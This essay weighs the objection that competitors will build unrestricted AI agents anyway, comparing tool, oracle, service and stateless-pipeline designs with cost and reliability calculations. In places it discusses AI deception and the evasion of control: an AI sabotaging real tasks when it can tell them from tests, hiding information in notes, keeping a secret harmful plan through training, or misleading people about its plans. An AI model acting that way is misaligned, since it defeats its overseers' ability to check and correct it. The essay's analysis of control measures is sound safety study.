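# Will people build unsafe AI anyway? How to judge this objection to restricted AI designs

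## The objection, the reply to it and the designs in question

A restricted AI design is one that limits a system's actions, memory, learning or goals for safety. Some restricted systems only answer questions. Others start every job with no memory of the last one, or wait for a person to approve each action. An unrestricted system has similar ability without those limits. Restriction is appealing because it seems to let people use very capable AI without first solving the hard problem of how to give a machine goals they can trust.

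Critics of restricted AI designs commonly object that companies and governments compete, so if an unrestricted system earns more money or wins more wars, somebody will build it, however careful everyone else is. On this view, a restricted design may work as intended and still leave the world no safer.

### The exchange of September 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether to pause AI development. Nora Belrose (2023) argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected arms-race pressure to keep major powers out of any treaty, and she expected the least careful researchers to move to laboratories in the countries that stayed out.

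In the comments, David Manheim, who had written a post for the debate, defended international limits on large models. Gerald Monroe replied that in 150 years no one had effectively banned a technology that was powerful, profitable or useful in war. Manheim offered two possible counterexamples, CFCs (refrigerant gases) and human cloning. He added that he would welcome a safe and useful artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), but said nobody had suggested a feasible way to prove one safe.

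Monroe believed that ordinary engineering already offered a way: a model that never changes after testing, starts each job afresh and sends its output through several checks. The only objection he had heard, he wrote, was that "humans will be tempted to build unsafe systems". His answer takes up two sentences, the last of which trails off, and it contains three separate claims:

- Unsafe systems perform measurably worse than the restricted design (the performance claim).
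- People will therefore build only a few of them (the numbers claim).
- Those few cannot leave the lab, because each needs thousands of accelerators, the chips on which AI models train and run (the containment claim).

Monroe gave no argument for the performance claim in that comment; he wrote that he would assume Manheim knew the reason. The closest he came was a calculation, in the same exchange, of how stacked checks reduce an error rate. Elsewhere on the forum, he made a weaker claim about military drones. He supposed that a simple and reliable control program would not be much worse than a complex one, and he called this an assumption about how much usefulness extra computing adds. A program that is "not much worse" may still be slightly worse. If the unrestricted system keeps even a small lead, builders have a reason to want it, and the numbers claim no longer follows.

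The importance of the hardware claim depends on whether the performance claim is true. If unsafe systems did worse at every job anyone cares about, no company or army would want one. Only curious, malicious or mistaken people would build them, and it would hardly matter how much hardware the systems needed. If unrestricted systems do better at some valuable jobs, little except their price limits their number, and the reply depends entirely on the hardware claim. Hardware needs would also be less of an obstacle in this case, because the builders would include well-funded firms that own thousands of accelerators. These firms would deliberately connect their systems to the outside world to serve customers, so the systems would not need to escape.

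If a few people still build unsafe AI, how much that matters depends on the damage one system can do. Monroe thought a single escaped AI would not end the world, since it would need surroundings that support its plans, and people could prepare the surroundings to be hostile. Manheim thought a single malign superintelligent system, once loose, almost certainly would. Someone who agrees with Manheim can accept that nearly all builders will choose the restricted design and still find the objection decisive.

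Monroe dismissed treaties because every party has too much incentive to cheat, and he expected societies with fewer scruples about AI to grow richer and force the rest to follow. Critics make the same argument against restricted designs. Monroe can consistently reject treaties and defend restricted designs only if the restrictions sacrifice little. A company that builds a restricted system gives up only the difference between that system and its unrestricted rival, whereas a country that pauses gives up the whole product. The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on the size of that difference.

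### Five restricted designs

People who discuss the objection often have different designs in mind, which limit different things. Most contrast with an agent, an AI that pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A tool AI computes and displays answers and leaves every action to people. His example, which the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it does not act to maximise any score in the world, and the driver may ignore it.

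An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. On a screen it could look identical to a tool, but Karnofsky's tool has no wants, while the oracle in much of the older discussion does. Either it has goals of its own and is kept in a box that people hope it can't escape, or its designers have somehow made it want to answer helpfully.

Eric Drexler's AI services design replaces one general system with many narrower ones. Each service performs a bounded task for a customer or another service, and none pursues the overall aim. The industry has instead built a few large general models, so anyone who wants Drexler's structure now would probably build it by dividing work among copies of one such model.

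That is close to the stateless pipeline that Monroe defended. An authorised user sends a request with its context in human-readable form. A detector compares the request with the model's training examples and flags the job if it is too unfamiliar. A fresh copy of the model, with fixed weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), then produces human-readable output. The operator tests that output, ideally in simulation, before anyone uses it. The copy keeps nothing for the next job. Monroe expected this to work because such a model cannot determine whether a task is real, whether other copies are checking its answers, or whether its training has ended. The operator can therefore give it thousands of test jobs and look for sabotage before giving it a real one.

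The non-agentic predictor is restricted through its training. Builders train a model only to predict, for instance to guess the next word of a text, and hope that it will have no aims concerning the world. The comments under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a post about making present-day AI methods safe, contain a useful debate over whether this hope is reasonable. One reason for the hope is that understanding things and having ideas do not seem to require an agent's architecture. But a model that has to predict human writing may do so by simulating a person deciding what to write, and that simulated person would be an agent. The post's writer remained sceptical but eventually conceded that prediction might reliably produce non-agents.

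### Restricted and safe are different properties

An unsafe system is one that is likely to do serious harm that its operators did not intend. No design on the list is free of that risk by definition. An oracle can return a plan that people carry out and regret. Anyone running a tool can turn it into an agent with a short program that executes whatever the tool recommends and feeds back the result. Monroe called GPT-4 perfectly safe on a local computer with a text terminal, provided there was no security hole through which the text could run commands. Manheim's technical reply was that the pipeline's safety also depends on conditions, chiefly that its designers have foreseen every way it could fail. When Monroe described models that know only the task in front of them, the commenter Daniel Filan pointed out that current models learn from an enormous share of the text on the internet. Wiping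 a model's memory of its last job does not remove what it learned from that text.

An unrestricted system is not necessarily unsafe either. Belrose argued optimistically that developers can inspect and alter every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a child or a dog. The standard training method repeatedly adjusts all those numbers toward whatever earns better ratings. A secret plan to harm people does nothing to improve the ratings, so she expected training to remove it. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of this kind at 1 to 2 percent. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, objected that such training might only teach an AI to play a nicer character, without giving it the goals its trainers intend. Both were reasoning from the language models of 2023, which gave them little evidence about agents that work unsupervised for days.

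The harm that the objection predicts therefore depends on two things, that somebody builds an unrestricted system and that the system is unsafe. Critics usually argue for the first and assume the second. If Belrose is right, the danger is small, and both the objection and the case for restrictions lose most of their force, so the objection matters most to people who think restrictions are necessary.

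The word "unsafe" in Monroe's reply is also ambiguous. If it describes a system that makes more mistakes at its job, the performance claim is nearly true by definition, and buyers would avoid such systems without being told to. But the critics are worried about a system that does the job better on most days and either causes harm rarely or harms people other than the buyer. Evidence that error-prone systems sell badly would not address that worry.

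### The performance gap and three kinds of competitiveness

The performance gap is how much better the unrestricted system does than the restricted one at equal cost. The performance claim is that the restricted system does better, which would make the gap negative. Other writers call the gap the safety tax or the alignment tax.

A single number can hide a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its builders can have it ready sooner than the rivals or not much later. He sketches three futures, which he does not claim are the likeliest, to show when each kind decides the outcome:

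- In the first, one laboratory's system reaches a level from which it improves extremely fast, and whoever controls it gains control of everything else. A rival project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses.
- In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. Cost and performance decide which designs spread, and arriving a little late hardly matters.
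- In the third, several powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade. Each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and the price of those advisers matters much less.

How well a restricted system competes can therefore depend on the setting. Kokotajlo gives the example of a system that deliberately avoids having a large effect on the world. He expects it to compete well in the gradually changing economy but badly as an adviser to a leader in conflict, who needs advice that has large effects.

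Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, divides competitiveness differently. He uses "training competitiveness" for how hard a system is to produce and "performance competitiveness" for what the finished system can do. The two are hard to separate in practice, because more spending on training usually buys more performance. Kokotajlo's division has the advantage of treating delay separately. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo argued that cost and date vary independently across safety schemes, and that doing better on one might even mean doing slightly worse on the other.

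The length of a competition also matters. Kokotajlo considers a version of the objection in which at least one builder gains an advantage by letting its AI cut corners that a safer AI would not. He replies that the gains from this may be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would make them decisive. But he notes that, given enough time, minor differences in cost and performance outweigh luck. A gap of a few percent might matter a great deal in a market that runs for thirty years, even if it would mean nothing in a two-year race.

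A large competitive gap does not by itself rule out a restricted design. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* concedes that a scheme with a major competitive penalty could still be useful if campaigners persuaded governments to stop people from building or deploying the more competitive unsafe systems. The post adds that this is also hard.

### An example to calculate with

For example, a company that fixes bugs, updates components and closes security holes in other firms' software could offer this service in two forms. Both would run on the same underlying model, so any difference between them would come from the restrictions.

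| | Restricted version | Unrestricted rival |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Separate, fresh model calls for each step | One agent that handles the whole job |
| Memory | None from earlier jobs | Keeps what it has learned about the customer's code |
| Length of a run | Minutes | Days |
| Checks | A separate output check on every change | The agent tests its own work |
| Deployment | An engineer approves each change | The agent deploys its own changes |

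All numbers for this service are illustrative. The restricted version uses \$10 of computing per job, and an engineer at \$100 an hour spends 12 minutes on approval, which adds \$20. A monthly budget of \$30,000 then pays for 1,000 jobs. The agent uses \$24 of computing per job because it works for longer, but it needs no approval, so the same budget pays for 1,250 jobs. If the work is equally good, the performance gap is 250 jobs a month in the agent's favour.

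The two versions may not do equally good work. If repairing the agent's mistakes costs the company an average of \$6 per job, the two versions are level, and above \$6 the restricted version is ahead. If customers bear that cost instead, the company still sees 250 extra jobs. Timing could favour either version. The restricted version can go on sale before anyone has a model reliable enough to work alone for days, but it may lose its customers once someone has such a model.

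### What a judge of the objection has to answer

Whether the objection defeats a particular design depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Does lifting the restriction make the system better at the job, as Gwern Branwen and others have argued that it generally will, and by what route?
2. Do the unrestricted system's own errors and misbehaviour cost its operator enough to cancel that advantage?
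3. How large is the remaining gap at equal cost, and has anyone measured it in a fair comparison?
4. Could a system that only predicts and explains match agents at the work people most want done?
5. Does the competition in question reward a gap of that size, and who pays when the less safe system does harm?
6. When developers have faced this choice, have they kept their restrictions?
7. Who owns enough hardware to run an unrestricted system, and would the need for hardware keep such a system where its owners put it?
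8. If some unrestricted systems exist anyway, can restricted systems, laws and inspections keep the harm small?

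## Why less restricted systems are expected to perform better

Monroe claims that unsafe systems perform worse, but Gwern makes a longer and better-developed argument for the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that he later revised. Gwern expects tool AIs to lose to agents for two reasons. A tool is worth less to its owner, because someone must still carry out its advice. It also ends up less intelligent, because an agent can choose actions that help it learn and reason better. These claims need different evidence, and a given restriction may cause only one of the two disadvantages.

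### The economic argument

People rarely want advice for its own sake, and a tool that only gives advice leaves them to do the rest of the work. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather get to the destination without driving. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that is useful for only a few microseconds.

That labour also takes time, and as the AI gets faster the human becomes the slowest step. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading: if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of the whole. The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

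$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times faster.

In the software-maintenance service from the previous section, an engineer spends 12 minutes approving each change. Suppose the model's part of the job takes 48 minutes, so that approval is 20 percent of an hour. Suppose also that the unrestricted rival needs the same 48 minutes of model time and no approval. (This ignores the agent's longer runs.)

| Speed of the model | Job with approval | Job without approval | Rival is faster by a factor of |
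|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.25 |
| 10 times faster | 16.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 3.5 |
| 100 times faster | 12.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 26 |

A model that is ten times faster makes the restricted service only about 3.6 times faster. No model can make it more than five times faster, because the 12 minutes remain. The rival gets the full tenfold gain. A restriction that seems to be a small disadvantage with today's model can therefore become a very large one with a later model, even if the restriction stays the same.

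Costs behave the same way. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the restricted job falls from \$30 to \$21 and the agent's job from \$24 to \$2.40. The monthly budget of \$30,000 then buys about 1,430 restricted jobs or 12,500 agent jobs. The agent's mistakes can also cost up to \$18.60 per job, rather than \$6, before it becomes more expensive than the restricted system.

These figures hold the engineer's time fixed, which is the assumption easiest to challenge. A company with a queue of routine updates can hire more engineers and approve many changes at once, so it spends more on wages but loses little time. The delay matters most when each step must wait for the one before it, or when attackers are already using the security hole.

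Gwern adds that the human may stop improving the result at all. In advanced chess, where people play in partnership with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, many of them weaker, left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. On Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. But chess has complete rules and an undisputed winner. In software, an engineer who approves a change may have information about the customer that the model lacks, so the point where humans stop improving the result could come much later.

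Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, or trial, error and reward. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the new system took account of how each recommendation affects what people watch afterwards. He described it as leading users toward "a different state", but this improvement for YouTube doesn't show that users were better off.

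Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but he allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters or worry about many systems failing together could slow or stop adoption. The economic argument supports expecting buyers to choose agents by default, though evidence of costly failures could still overturn that expectation.

### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes that competition favours general agents. He argues that customers value particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. A collection of specialised services could therefore supply everything a general agent could. It would also be easier to test, because developers can examine each component separately and use independent systems to check one another.

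Much of this is compatible with Gwern's economic argument. Drexler argues against a general agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals. He counts bounded agents, such as self-driving cars, as services, so he accepts that customers want AI to act.

He argues that people can avoid slowing a process down by setting its objectives and watching for trouble from outside, rather than taking part in it. He makes this point about basic AI research, whose products don't have to affect the world directly, and says that applications raise different concerns. He expects competition to push people to leave tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and fast trading, to machines. But he thinks leaders have time to make strategic choices themselves, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also give them excellent options to choose from.

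In the maintenance service, this might mean that the engineer sets a policy and approves only the riskiest tenth of the changes, so approval averages 1.2 minutes per job. A tenfold faster model then cuts the average job from 49.2 minutes to 6, a speed-up of about 8.2 times, which is close to the unrestricted rival's. But the company has recovered this speed by loosening the restriction. Nine in ten changes now reach customers without human review, so whether the service is still safe depends on how well the company can predict which changes are risky.

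Drexler also concedes that advanced AI services would make general agents easier to build. Since many people want to build them, he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. So his economic case, if correct, would reduce the number of unrestricted systems, but not to zero.

### How choosing actions can improve learning

Gwern puts more weight on his claim about intelligence. Some data is more informative than other data, and some parts of a problem need more computation than others. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and what to try next should therefore do better than one that must work with whatever it receives, even when the task is only to produce an answer.

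Searching for a bug shows how much a system can gain by choosing its own tests. Suppose a program has gone through 1,000 versions, and a bug introduced in one of them remains in all later versions. A system that chooses its own tests starts with version 500. If that version has the bug, the bug entered then or earlier. Otherwise, it entered later. Each test halves the remaining candidates, so ten tests are enough to identify the version that introduced the bug. A system given results for ten versions picked at random would still have about 170 candidates left on average, and it would need results for nearly all the versions to be sure of the answer.

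Researchers call this active learning. In a toy problem from a 2010 survey by Settles, which Gwern cites, a passive learner needs a number of examples that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, while a learner that chooses its examples needs a number that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Real problems are rarely this simple, and the gain is usually smaller.

Less restricted systems can also learn from situations that human data doesn't cover, as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, did. Its builders first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. They then had it play against itself, with a reward for winning, and it became better than any human. In self-play it reached positions that no human game contained and found out what happened next. A program that only copies people can fail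 badly in such positions. Gwern gives the example of a strategy so poor that no competent player would try it, so the human games never show how to respond to it.

In both cases, however, a restricted design could keep most of the benefit. Someone could run the tests that the bug-finding system specifies on an isolated copy of the program, so the system does not need permission to change the customer's software. AlphaGo played against itself in a simulated game, and the finished program could only display its recommended move.

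Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include both attention (the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input) and automatic searches for better training settings. These methods improve AI systems, but an oracle can use attention without gaining any power to spend money or send messages. The argument is strong against a tool that learns only from a fixed collection of data, but weaker against a system that learned by acting in a simulation and now only answers questions.

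A system can learn some things only from real work. No simulation contains all the peculiarities of a customer's code, and a system that starts each job afresh can't use what it learned about them on earlier jobs. Drexler's account of self-driving cars suggests a partial remedy. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved version centrally and tests it before release. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times faster than one. A maintenance company could do the same with records of past jobs, but its customers would have to agree to share them, and the system wouldn't improve until the next release.

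### The superset proof and its limits

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to take no action except giving an answer. Where acting doesn't help, it behaves as a tool and does equally well; where acting helps, it does better. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of all strategies open to an agent, $T$ the smaller set that only gives answers, and $V$ the value of a strategy to the owner. Since $A$ contains $T$,

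$$\max_{a \in A} V(a) \;\ge\; \max_{t \in T} V(t).$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Companies have to choose between the agent and the tool they can train with their available data and money. A larger set of strategies includes more bad ones as well as more good ones, and training may settle on a bad one. Gwern himself says the argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. He also notes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe the two are equally intelligent, since the inequality allows for a tie.

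If the maintenance agent wrongly deploys a change in one job out of a hundred, and each mistake costs the company \$600, errors add an average of \$6 to the cost of each job. At the original prices, this cancels the agent's entire lead. A perfect agent would not make these mistakes, but the company cannot buy one. It also has to test its agent to find out how often it makes them. A tool doesn't need this testing because it has no connection to the customer's servers and so cannot deploy changes.

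Giving a system more freedom can also make it more expensive to run. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a system in which language models search for good ways to run reinforcement learning. It compares a fixed workflow, with set prompts at each stage, to an agent that organised the whole process itself. The agent's use of the language model cost 73 times as much because it carried the full conversation through every decision. An ideal agent could have adopted the cheaper workflow, as the proof requires, but this one did not. The comparison may favour the workflow because the system's developers designed it themselves, and the figure covers only the charge for using the model.

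The proof shows only that an agent need not be worse than a tool, given enough data, training and testing. How far current systems fall short of that ideal has to be measured.

### A tool that recommends an agent

*Tools want to become agents*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, has a similar title but makes a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. A plan could have the same effect without openly proposing this, either by copying the software into another system or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

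A commenter replied that a tool told to do something limited and then stop has no reason to create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Google Maps does not give a route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still create an agent. He conceded that he could show this only in a toy example, and that how far it generalises to real systems was an open question.

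Armstrong also worried that the tool might mislead people about its plan. Drexler has a good reply to this worry, which is to train the adviser to maximise the result on the condition that the client accepts the plan. Suppose plan X would be worth 100 if followed and plan Y would be worth 60, but the client has a 30 percent chance of following X and a 90 percent chance of following Y. If developers train the adviser simply to produce results, X scores 30 and Y scores 54, and the adviser also gains by making either plan sound more attractive than it is. If they use Drexler's method, X scores 100 and Y scores 60, and persuasion adds nothing. Drexler admits that competition may still reward developers who build persuasive advisers.

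Armstrong's method removes the motive for deception, but an honest adviser could still recommend an agent. In the maintenance service, approval makes up \$20 of the \$30 cost of each job, so any competent adviser, human or machine, who had to cut that cost would look at approval first. Recommending an agent would be sound only if the agent really was better value. His argument therefore describes one way an existing performance gap could lead users of a restricted system to abandon the restriction, but it is not separate evidence that the gap exists.

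### How much of the work is prediction?

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a different view in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. A forklift has no aims, but a person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Barak suggested that large language models provide intelligence in the same way. By his estimate, their builders spend 99.9 percent of the computing on training the model to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection of data. A small amount of further training then turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. He argued that training on this scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward at each of trillions of steps.

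Barak expected people to build agents, and he did not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. If Barak is right, a restricted system and an unrestricted one can share almost all of their intelligence.

That would help restricted designs in one respect, but it would also hurt them, because if agency adds only a thousandth to the cost of training, anyone with a capable predictor can afford to turn it into an agent. A commenter on the post made this point, citing AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, and added that competition pushes people to turn predictors into agents.

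### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 suggest

Barak's figure described training at the time, and developers have since changed their methods. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era in which progress came from scaling up next-word prediction, followed by a large shift towards reinforcement learning. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* dates the new trend from late 2024 and explains that it could move so fast because reinforcement learning initially used so little computing that developers could increase that amount 10- or 100-fold before they doubled the total for a model.

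A thin layer of later training seems to have produced large gains. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. At one company, that layer may no longer be thin. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, quotes the coding company Cursor as reporting that it used more computing for the later training of Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model.

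Prediction still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between prediction and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend can't safely be extrapolated very far. But these shares are hundreds of times Barak's 0.1 percent, and they still leave most of the computing for prediction.

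Some evidence also supports Gwern's view that acting teaches a model things that copying does not. *PivotRL* (2026) reports that training agents on recorded examples takes little compute but often makes them worse at tasks outside those examples, while full reinforcement learning preserves their wider abilities but takes much more compute. PivotRL combines the two, starting from recorded runs and adding a limited amount of practice. On coding tasks, it came close to full reinforcement learning with a quarter as many turns of practice. Some acting therefore seems to help, but a model may need less of it than full reinforcement learning uses.

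Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against building superhuman AI, says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025 and attributes this to demand from users and investors. The campaign has an interest in this conclusion, but the companies' announcements are public. Drexler's expectation that specialised services would win has held up less well, although the agents on sale still perform bounded tasks and are not the self-modifying systems he argued against.

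The evidence on intelligence supports a narrower claim than Gwern's. Reinforcement learning has made models better, including at answering questions, but developers do much of this training in environments they build for it. They can then release the model as an agent, or limit it to on-screen output and have a person approve its proposals. An oracle or a stateless pipeline can therefore keep most of the gain from training, and its disadvantages are mainly delay, lack of memory and the effort of getting approval.

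The non-agentic predictor is in a worse position because the restriction applies to its training. Its builders must either give up the gains from reinforcement learning or use it and lose the main reason to expect the model to have no aims of its own.

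## Why unsafe systems might perform worse

Gwern's case for agents depends on the agents working well, and Monroe doubted that unrestricted ones would work well enough to sell. He did not explain why in the September 2023 comment, but in other online discussions he argued that companies need AI that almost never fails at its job, and that only a tightly restricted design can be that reliable. In his view, engineers could not debug a system that, like a person, has its own goals and changes over time. Nobody would need to contain such a system, because it would never be good enough to use. He expected at least 90 percent of the AIs that compete with human professionals to be stateless.

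### The reliability argument

Monroe borrowed his method from the way engineers build safety-critical machines. They set a maximum failure rate, measure the actual rate and change the design until it meets the limit. The measurement is useful only if the system that goes to work is the one they tested, and if it works under similar conditions. Each part of Monroe's stateless pipeline is meant to help secure this:

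- Fixed weights keep the working model identical to the tested one. A model that goes on learning from its customers could have a different failure rate by next week.
- A fresh start for every job removes accumulated state, the information that a program builds up as it runs. Monroe blamed this for most software failures.
- The detector for unfamiliar jobs keeps real work within the range that the tests covered.
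- Extra checking stages catch errors before they reach anyone, and engineers add stages until the measured failure rate meets the specification.

A stateless system can still serve a returning customer. Monroe pointed out that large online services consist of many small programs that keep nothing between requests and receive the user's data each time. An AI could get its notes the same way, in a file that people can read. The operator could check the file for information hidden by the model by giving it to a different model and seeing whether that model could continue the work.

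Some machines cannot simply halt when they meet something unfamiliar. For a surgical robot, Monroe proposed a physical tether, electromechanical interlocks and limited network links, so that it could kill at most one person, the patient.

An unrestricted system might pass all the same tests, but its operator would have less reason to expect the results to hold afterwards. Monroe's claim is therefore about predictability and is compatible with Gwern's claim that agents are more intelligent.

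### The Patriot missile and the Therac-25

Monroe named two disasters as examples of accumulated state. One involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock. The software counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the Patriot's version was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

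$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, and the system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky.

Monroe is right about this case. The fault was in the arithmetic, but it became deadly only because the count kept growing, and restarting the system would have reset the count. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before the attack, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it.

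The Therac-25 fits his account less well. This radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found more than one software fault. In Tyler, Texas, the operator corrected the treatment settings within a few seconds of entering them, and part of the software missed the correction. This timing error did not depend on anything left over from earlier patients. In Yakima, Washington, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. The counter did accumulate, but it could go through hundreds of passes while staff set up a single treatment, so restarting the machine for each patient would not reliably have helped.

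The manufacturer had also left out the hardware interlocks that protected patients on an earlier model, which had some of the same software faults. The Therac-25 is therefore better evidence for Monroe's independent checks than for his rule against memory.

### What extra checks achieve

Monroe illustrated the checking stages with a language model that has to obey a list of rules. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10 percent of its outputs. A second stage has the model check each output and block any violation it finds, and this check misses 20 percent of violations. The failure rate of the whole is then

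$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02,$$

or 2 percent. Monroe thought this might be good enough for the chatbots of the time but not for a steel mill, where a robot that made mistakes so often would probably break itself and cost more in repairs than a human operator. So the engineers would build a simulated mill, add more checks and keep going.

The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to fail on an output the model got wrong than on any other. But a checker that is a copy of the model may well misread a rule in the same way. If the checker misses 60 percent of the errors the model actually makes, the failure rate is 6 percent, three times the estimate.

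More checks may not help much. The 60 percent miss rate could arise if half of the errors fall in a blind spot that every copy shares and the checker misses 20 percent of the rest. The table compares this case with independent checks.

| Number of checks | Failure rate if checks are independent | Failure rate if half of errors are in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
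| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 5.002% |

If the checks share a blind spot, the rate never falls below 5 percent. Only a different kind of check can lower it further, such as running the program, simulating the machine or asking a person. Monroe seems to have known this. He took his idea from Mobileye's self-driving technology, which he described as three systems that look for obstacles separately, using cameras, laser scanners and radar. He expected most of its failures to come from the connections between the three. Language models from different companies are probably less independent than a camera and a radar, since they learn from much of the same text.

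Monroe could also reply that he never needed the multiplication, because he would measure the failure rate of the finished pipeline. In this example, testers who recognise every error would find the true rate of 6 percent. But if the testers also share the blind spot, they will see only the visible errors that the checker misses, which are 1 percent of outputs. The pipeline would then appear to meet a 1 percent specification while failing 6 percent of the time.

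Checking also has drawbacks. If each of five independent checks wrongly rejects 5 percent of good outputs, together they reject about 23 percent. Stricter specifications also require more testing. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one job in 10,000 fails, engineers need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure.

### Long tasks

Reliability matters more in long tasks because small error rates compound. If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $r$, and a single error ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability $r^n$. A 100-step job succeeds about 37 percent of the time when each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 82 percent of the time when each step is 99.8 percent reliable.

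Monroe's checker is enough to make that difference. If it misses only 20 percent of errors, it cuts the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. In this best case for the performance claim, a restricted pipeline with a check at every step could finish more than twice as many long jobs as an unchecked agent. If the checker misses 60 percent of the errors actually made, the success rate rises only to about 55 percent.

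But an agent can have checks too. It can run its tests after every step and go back when it finds a mistake. An agent that repairs 80 percent of its own errors gets the same 82 percent. Its operator can also freeze its weights and test it in simulation. Most of what makes Monroe's pipeline reliable is ordinary good engineering, which the builder of an unrestricted system can copy. The argument therefore shows that careless systems perform worse, but not that unrestricted ones do. Showing that would require an argument based on the features a builder cannot copy without restricting the agent: the lack of memory, the refusal of unfamiliar jobs and the human approval.

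### Manheim's technical reply

Manheim accepted that the method works if the designers have foreseen every failure (a complete threat model, in his terms) and can specify forbidden behavior in terms of the system's outputs. He thought designers could sometimes meet these conditions for single tasks, but not for AGI.

He also disputed the Mobileye comparison. The company's published safety rules, he said, are meant to keep a car from being responsible for accidents, which reduces collisions but doesn't rule them out, and they depend on a complete model of driving and of the ways it can fail. The two men were partly discussing different things, since Monroe meant redundant sensors and Manheim meant the rules for driving. Even so, redundant sensors protect only against failures that at least one of them can detect.

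The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how an incomplete threat model can leave a system dangerous even after a fix. After an overdose in 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, changed the mechanism and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued because software was causing them.

Manheim argued that nobody can define the full range of outputs they would want from a general system, and that a system with a defined range is narrow by definition. Monroe replied that GPT-4 could write programs it had never seen, even though it could only produce text. He added that a robot fixed to a mount could be just as general, with outputs limited to the commands its wires carry.

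Monroe's answer is to limit where an output can go, which doesn't address Manheim's worry about what the output contains. In the software-maintenance service, the company can restrict the model to proposing changes to one customer's code, but it can't list in advance every change that would open a security hole. Tests will find the kinds of hole that testers think of, and a person will then install the changes that contain other kinds.

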